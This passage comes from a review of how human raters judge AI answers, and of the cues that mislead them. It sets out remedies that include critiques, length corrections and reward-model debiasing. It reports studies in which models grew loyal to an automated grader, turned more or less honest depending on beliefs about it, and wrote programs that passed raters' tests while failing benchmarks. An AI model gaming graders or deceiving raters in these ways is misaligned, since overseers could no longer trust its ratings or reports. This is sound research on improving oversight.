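The late version could look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it believed about the grader. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models they had trained to favour a particular party. The method usually identified the right party, but a model trained to favour users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. The measure may therefore overstate loyalty to the grader in some models, though this alone wouldn't explain why the loyalty grew during training.

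The study doesn't show that human ratings teach models to please raters. The invented documents described an automated grader, most of the tests involved coding, and OpenAI didn't release the o3 versions used. A chatbot trained on people's votes may have learned only separate habits, such as writing long answers and sounding confident.

*Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, gives a reason the type of training might matter. More varied training in the model makes reward-seeking more likely to prevail over separate habits, because a habit of adding headings earns reward only where headings are rewarded, while working out what the grader wants earns it almost everywhere.

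The distinction affects how far a lens analysis can be trusted. If a model has learned a habit, the cues in its answers should stay roughly the same across settings. A model that adjusts its answers to get high ratings may show fewer misleading cues in a test only because it has detected what is being tested.

### How training wears out a cue

Training can also make a cue less useful to the next group of raters. Many real cues have a ceiling, and once nearly every answer has neat headings, raters can't use headings to tell good answers from bad ones. This doesn't happen in the example with normal distributions, where training raises the average level of the cue but leaves its correlation with correctness unchanged.

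Suppose a model knows the answers to half of a set of questions, and training can't change which ones. Before training, it adds a cue such as a precise-looking figure to 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If the cue raises the reward by 0.3 and b is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the cue by about 20 for both correct and wrong answers.

| | Before training | After training |
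|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with the cue | 80% | 99% |
| Wrong answers with the cue | 40% | 93% |
| Chance that an answer with the cue is correct | 67% | 51% |
| Correlation between the cue and correctness | 0.41 | 0.14 |

If a rater judges only by this cue, their achievement falls from 0.41 to 0.14, even though they judge the same way as before. Only 15% of answers without the cue are now correct, down from 25%, so its absence is an even stronger sign of error. But only 4% of answers lack the cue, so this rarely helps the rater.

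Wen and colleagues' programming study gives the most direct evidence of such a change. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, so passing a few simple tests was a useful sign of correctness. After training, wrong programs could pass all of a rater's three to five tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its mistake was easy to find.

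The trained model made fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters look for first, and its wrong programs were harder to read. Raters were less able to follow the logic, so they relied more on the tests that the model had learned to pass. Test results reflect what a program does, which makes them more than a surface cue. Even a cue with a real connection to correctness can therefore become less reliable when training rewards it directly.

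The next round of ratings depends on which answers developers collect. If both answers in each pair come from the trained model, both will usually have the cue, and raters will have to choose on other grounds. Training may then start to make the next cue they use less informative too. If raters compare the trained model's answers with those of a model that lacks the cue, they can keep preferring answers with the cue after it has stopped being informative.

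A reward model trained on new ratings could partly adjust, because the cue would be less strongly linked in those ratings to the quality that raters recognise. A model trained on ratings of older answers would keep rewarding the cue as if it were still as good a sign of quality as it was then. Raters may be just as slow to adjust if nobody tells them which of their choices were wrong.

None of these studies followed the whole cycle. That would require measuring a cue's validity and how much weight raters give it before training, measuring both again on the trained model's answers to the same questions, and repeating this after another round of ratings and training.

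## Can reliance on misleading cues be reduced?

Several remedies make ratings or reward models depend less on misleading cues, but most tests measure only whether a bias shrank, which doesn't guarantee more accurate judgments. The clearest gains in accuracy come from giving raters new evidence, such as quotations from relevant web pages. Corrections to the data or the reward model have had less consistent results, and in one experiment a penalty on length made a model's answers less accurate.

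### Telling raters what the cues are worth

A rater could learn how well each cue predicts answer quality (its validity), how much weight they give it, or how the two compare. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues, in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, tested which of these improves judgment. *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*, by Balzer, Hammer and colleagues, summarizes that work as finding that the cue validities were the necessary part.

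The worked example of the lens model suggests why it helps to tell raters how valid a cue is. A rater who learns only that they give length a weight of 0.60 can't tell whether that is too much. If they also learn that its validity is 0.10, they know to give it less weight.

Karelaia and Hogarth found a similar pattern in 163 task settings that recorded performance before and after practice. Achievement rose by 0.18 on average. They measured the judge's own contribution by G × R_s, which combines how well the judge weights the cues with how consistently the judge applies those weights. It rose by 0.35 when participants received feedback on the cue validities and by 0.28 when they received no feedback. Feedback on validities still predicted more improvement after adjustment for the two groups' different tasks and starting levels. Neither feedback on participants' own weights nor feedback on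 whether each judgment was right had a detectable effect. The benefit of learning the validities was clear only for G × R_s, not for achievement.

Feedback can also lower performance. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, a review of 607 effects from feedback of all kinds, found that feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but that more than a third of the interventions lowered it.

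Before people who rate AI answers can be given such feedback, someone has to measure each cue's validity on answers that have been checked independently. The validities would differ between kinds of question and go out of date as training made the cues less reliable.

Paying people to try harder may not be enough. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked AI-suggested labels for tables of emissions data. A bonus for the best performers didn't improve accuracy. Requiring people to correct the errors they found raised accuracy only from 66% to 68%. People who liked AI less were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer of the AI's errors.

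### Showing raters evidence

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested help with fact-checking. Crowdworkers judged whether 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models were accurate, and the researchers compared their verdicts with labels from more careful human raters. Those labels could contain errors, but they didn't come from the crowdworkers being tested.

The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual crowdworkers. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the crowdworkers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the crowd's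 verdict on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

Different groups of crowdworkers then judged the difficult sentences, each seeing different parts of the AI's output. Search results and quotations helped the people who saw them without the AI's verdict. When that verdict was right, their accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for people with no help. When it was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

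Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. In lens model terms, the verdict was a new cue with low validity on these sentences, and people gave it too much weight. They could compare a quotation with the sentence themselves.

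When more raters judged each sentence, the majority vote of those who saw the quotations was right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. The quotations may not account for all of that gain, because Jain and colleagues compared these raters with an earlier group who had less practice. In a later round, unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. By then the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the tool's full output with a confidence score made people less accurate. Practice may have helped more than the tool did, unless the weaker raters had dropped out.

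### Critiques written by AI

A critique points to a specific fault, so a rater can check it without first having to find it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this on summaries of long passages. Some summaries contained a fault that their writer had planted and recorded. Raters listed every fault they could find, either alone or with up to eight AI-written critiques to consult.

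| Summaries with a planted fault | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who found the planted fault | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The planted faults were known independently of the raters' judgments, so raters really did detect more. Even with help, they missed more than half of the planted faults. The share of criticisms that were valid hardly fell, but raters made more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones must have risen from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

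Critiques lowered the average rating of ordinary model-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Nobody established the correct ratings for those summaries, so raters may have noticed more real flaws, become too harsh, or both.

OpenAI later trained a model called CriticGPT to review computer code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). To give it difficult examples, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and describe them. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code, even though the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. It also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's review covered more of the real problems than contractors working alone. They raised more false alarms than contractors working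 alone but fewer than CriticGPT.

The same team ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. Where it reported a problem, a second rater read the critique and reviewed the answer, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's quality. When second raters reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The difference probably overstates how much the critiques changed raters' minds, because CriticGPT had first picked out the answers it considered faulty. Nobody independently checked whether the second raters were right.

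Longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more false alarms, and McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance would produce the best training data. They didn't train a model on the assisted ratings. They warn that a critic can introduce consistent biases of its own, which averaging the ratings wouldn't remove.

### Adjusting the score for length

Developers can also leave the ratings as they are and correct the results. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. The length-controlled version, by Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto (2024), fits a regression that predicts the judge's choices from the model being tested, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length between the two answers. It then calculates how often the model would win if both answers were the same length. Arena's style control uses the same idea.

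Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and the regression attributes 0.30 of that to its longer answers. At equal length, the log-odds would be 0.11 and the win rate 53%.

Whether a remedy seems to work can depend on which of the two scores is used. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used a small reward model, GRM, to choose the best and worst of several answers, and trained Llama-3-8B on those choices. They repeated this after subtracting 0.001 from each answer's reward for every character it contained.

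| Reward used to choose the answers | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 47.5% | 37.5% | 2,193 |
| GRM with a length penalty | 40.2% | 44.5% | 1,571 |

The penalty raised one of the model's scores and lowered the other. Readers will trust the length-controlled score if they think the extra 600 characters were padding, and the ordinary score if they think the characters were useful. The table doesn't show which view is right, because both scores come from the same LLM judge and neither measures whether the answers were correct.

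### Changing the reward model from inside

A length penalty treats every character alike. Shinoda and his co-authors tried to be more selective by finding the neurons in a reward model that respond to five surface features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type and words repeated from the question. They ran 500 examples through the model and measured how strongly each neuron's activity correlated with each feature. When the model scores a new answer, their method sets the most strongly correlated neurons to their median activity over the 500 examples. Those neurons then have the same activity for every answer, so they can't contribute directly to differences in reward. The method changes fewer than 2% of the model's neurons and needs no retraining.

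The table shows how often two reward models picked the better answer on RewardBench. The last two columns split the pairs by whether the better answer was longer or shorter.

| Reward model | All pairs | Better answer longer | Better answer shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 89.0% | 89.9% | 89.3% |
| GRM with neurons fixed | 89.1% | 90.2% | 89.4% |
| GRM with length penalty | 89.1% | 88.1% | 91.0% |
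| FsfairX | 86.7% | 95.1% | 77.9% |
| FsfairX with neurons fixed | 86.8% | 95.3% | 78.0% |
| FsfairX with length penalty | 89.7% | 93.5% | 85.1% |

Shinoda and colleagues' method avoids the usual trade-off, in which a reward model gets better at recognising good short answers but worse at recognising good long ones. They emphasise this advantage, but it arises mainly because the method changes so little. On pairs where the better answer was shorter, it produced fewer than one extra correct choice per thousand. FsfairX had a serious problem with such pairs, and the crude length penalty removed much of it but made the model slightly less accurate elsewhere.

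The effects were larger in language models trained on the corrected rewards. With corrected rewards from FsfairX, Llama's ordinary win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.7% to 51.2%, and its length-controlled win rate rose from 37.8% to 39.5%. These results are similar to those from a reward model ten times the size, but they again reflect an LLM judge's preferences.

### A separate term for the raters' bias

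Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, correct for bias while the model learns from the votes. Their method extends DPO, which trains a language model directly on pairs of answers. The developer first names a feature to correct for, such as being much longer than the other answer. Let d be 1 for an answer that has the feature and 0 for one that doesn't, and let θ_k be rater k's liking for it. Then

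P(rater k prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + θ_k (d_A − d_B))))

Training estimates the rewards and the bias terms together, but the language model learns only the rewards. A vote changes the model more when the formula gave the losing answer a higher chance of winning. If two answers have equal rewards and the raters have no bias, each has a 50% chance. If the bias term θ_k is 1 instead, the long answer has a 73% chance and the short one 27%. A vote for the long answer then changes the model about half as much as it would without the bias, and a vote for the short answer changes it more.

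Ferrara's team first tested this on simulated raters with known biases. They signed every answer with a first name and made the raters favour certain names. Ordinary DPO raised the share of favoured names from about 50% to between 96% and 99%, and BA-DPO removed 81 to 95% of that shift. They then used votes from 227 real people. DPO made a small model's answers 96 tokens longer, and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. Scores from a reward model showed no clear loss of quality, but the reward model scored longer answers higher, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct.

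Giving each rater a separate bias term made almost no difference to the trained model. The model's input doesn't identify who cast each vote, so it can learn only the bias that raters share.

That shared bias also can't be measured from votes. Suppose the reward for every long answer goes up by 0.5 and every rater's θ goes down by 0.5. The two changes cancel, and the formula gives the same probability for every vote. The votes are therefore equally consistent with long answers being better and with everyone having a bias towards length. Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes determine how raters' biases differ from one another but not their average. By default, BA-DPO keeps the feature about as common as in the starting model. The authors call this a normative choice, and it assumes that the starting model's answers were about the right length.

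### Correcting one cue can strengthen another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues object more generally to corrections of this kind. Developers usually use a fixed set of answers to estimate how much a reward model relies on a cue, then remove that reliance and check the result on similar answers. But the model being trained then produces different answers, in which the cues may be related differently. The corrected reward still favours other cues, and the model being trained can shift towards those instead.

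The formula for how training shifts a model shows how this can happen. With several normally distributed features, each with a standard deviation of 1, every feature's weight is multiplied by its correlation with the feature of interest, and the shift in that feature is the sum of these products divided by b. Suppose a reward model gives length and confident wording a weight of 0.2 each, with b = 0.1. The table shows how many standard deviations confident wording rises with and without the weight on length.

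| Correlation of length and confidence in the starting model | Rise in confidence before | Rise in confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| +0.5 | 3 | 2 |

In the first row, long answers tend to be less confident, perhaps because they have room for caveats. Rewarding length therefore limited the rise in confidence, and removing that reward doubles the rise. The weight on confidence never changed, so inspecting the reward model would not reveal a problem. In the last row, removing the reward for length makes the model less confident.

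Lamparth and colleagues prove a stronger version of this. They construct four starting models for which the corrected reward model gets identical results on the fixed collection, even if the true quality of every answer there is known. Training nevertheless leads to four different outcomes:

- true quality improves and no other misleading cue shifts
- true quality improves but another misleading cue shifts as well
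- another misleading cue shifts and quality doesn't improve
- quality falls because the correction removed something useful

Checks on a fixed collection can't distinguish these outcomes. The proof doesn't show how often each one occurs in practice.

Their main experiment did measure correctness. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with a recent reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, and repeated each setting four times.

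| Result after training | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the change. The penalty didn't change accuracy on multiple-choice questions or the model's tendency to give in to users. The 15 percentage point loss in accuracy on open questions is serious, but the experiment doesn't show that the shift towards confidence caused it. The penalty may have harmed accuracy in another way, for example by discouraging the model from working through a question before answering. The result also comes from only one small model and one reward model.

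Other evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond this case. Ferrara and colleagues tested R-DPO, a version of DPO that penalises length, at its published strength. Answers shrank to 138 tokens, but 70% had formatting such as headings or bold type, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could also favour sycophancy in that setting.

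A correction can also fail on the cue it targets. Lamparth's team applied a published length correction to five reward models. The average size of the correlation between length and reward, pooled over many prompts, fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models now preferred shorter answers on AlpacaEval, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. On school maths problems, all five favoured longer answers. The pooled figure did not show these opposite errors. Choosing answers with one of the corrected reward models lowered maths accuracy by 3.6 points.

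Not every correction fails this way. The method of Fein and colleagues, which deletes a cue's direction from the reward model's internal activity, still improved results with four of the five reward models when the team retested it. But of 30 published works on such corrections, none reported enough to show that its correction had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. Thirteen didn't measure the quality of the answers produced under the corrected reward.

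The authors propose judging a correction by the answers it leads to. A developer would train briefly with the corrected reward, or have a model write many answers and keep the highest-scoring ones. They would then measure length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness, and repeat the test with at least two different starting models. The authors prove that a developer can use this kind of test to tell the outcomes apart if they know the true quality of the answers and track every misleading cue that might shift. This is practical for questions with known answers, but for open-ended advice, the developer is usually relying on the ratings to learn the true quality.

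### What no adjustment can supply

The lens model equation distinguishes two errors that an adjustment can fix. Fitting a reward model to the ratings can make the use of cues more consistent, which raises R_s. Changing the model's weights can bring them closer to the cues' actual validity, which raises G, but only if somebody knows how well each cue predicts answer quality.

The rater in the worked example gave length a weight of 0.60, confident wording 0.40 and checkable sources 0.35. A developer could fit a model to this rater's ratings and then set the weights on length and confident wording to zero. The table shows the fitted model's achievement under two of the earlier sets of validities.

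| Validity of length, confidence and sources | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 0.45, 0.30, 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

Both rows have the same ratings, measured bias and correction, but the correction helps a lot in the first row and does a lot of harm in the second. To find out which row applies, a developer has to check some of the answers independently.

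Even a developer who knows the validities faces a limit, which depends on how well the cues predict correctness (R_e) and on what else the rater noticed (C). The best linear combination of the cues and the rater's judgment has an achievement of

√(R_e² + C² (1 − R_e²))

because the rater's extra information can explain only a share C² of whatever the cues leave unexplained. With R_e = 0.60 and C = 0.10, the limit is 0.61. If the cues are nearly useless, with R_e = 0.20, and the rater noticed nothing else, it is 0.20. More complicated formulas can extract more from the cues than a weighted sum does, but they can't extract information that neither the cues nor the ratings contain.

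Raising the limit requires new information. If raters in the first case checked enough claims to raise C from 0.10 to 0.50, the limit would rise from 0.61 to 0.72. Quotations and critiques can also raise C when they contain something true that the rater would otherwise have missed. Averaging many ratings can raise it too, but only if some of the raters noticed the errors.

In the cake-pan example, perfectly correcting the ratings for length, bold type and confident tone would remove the wrong answer's advantage. But if no rater had compared the areas of the pans, the corrected ratings would still give no reason to prefer the right answer.
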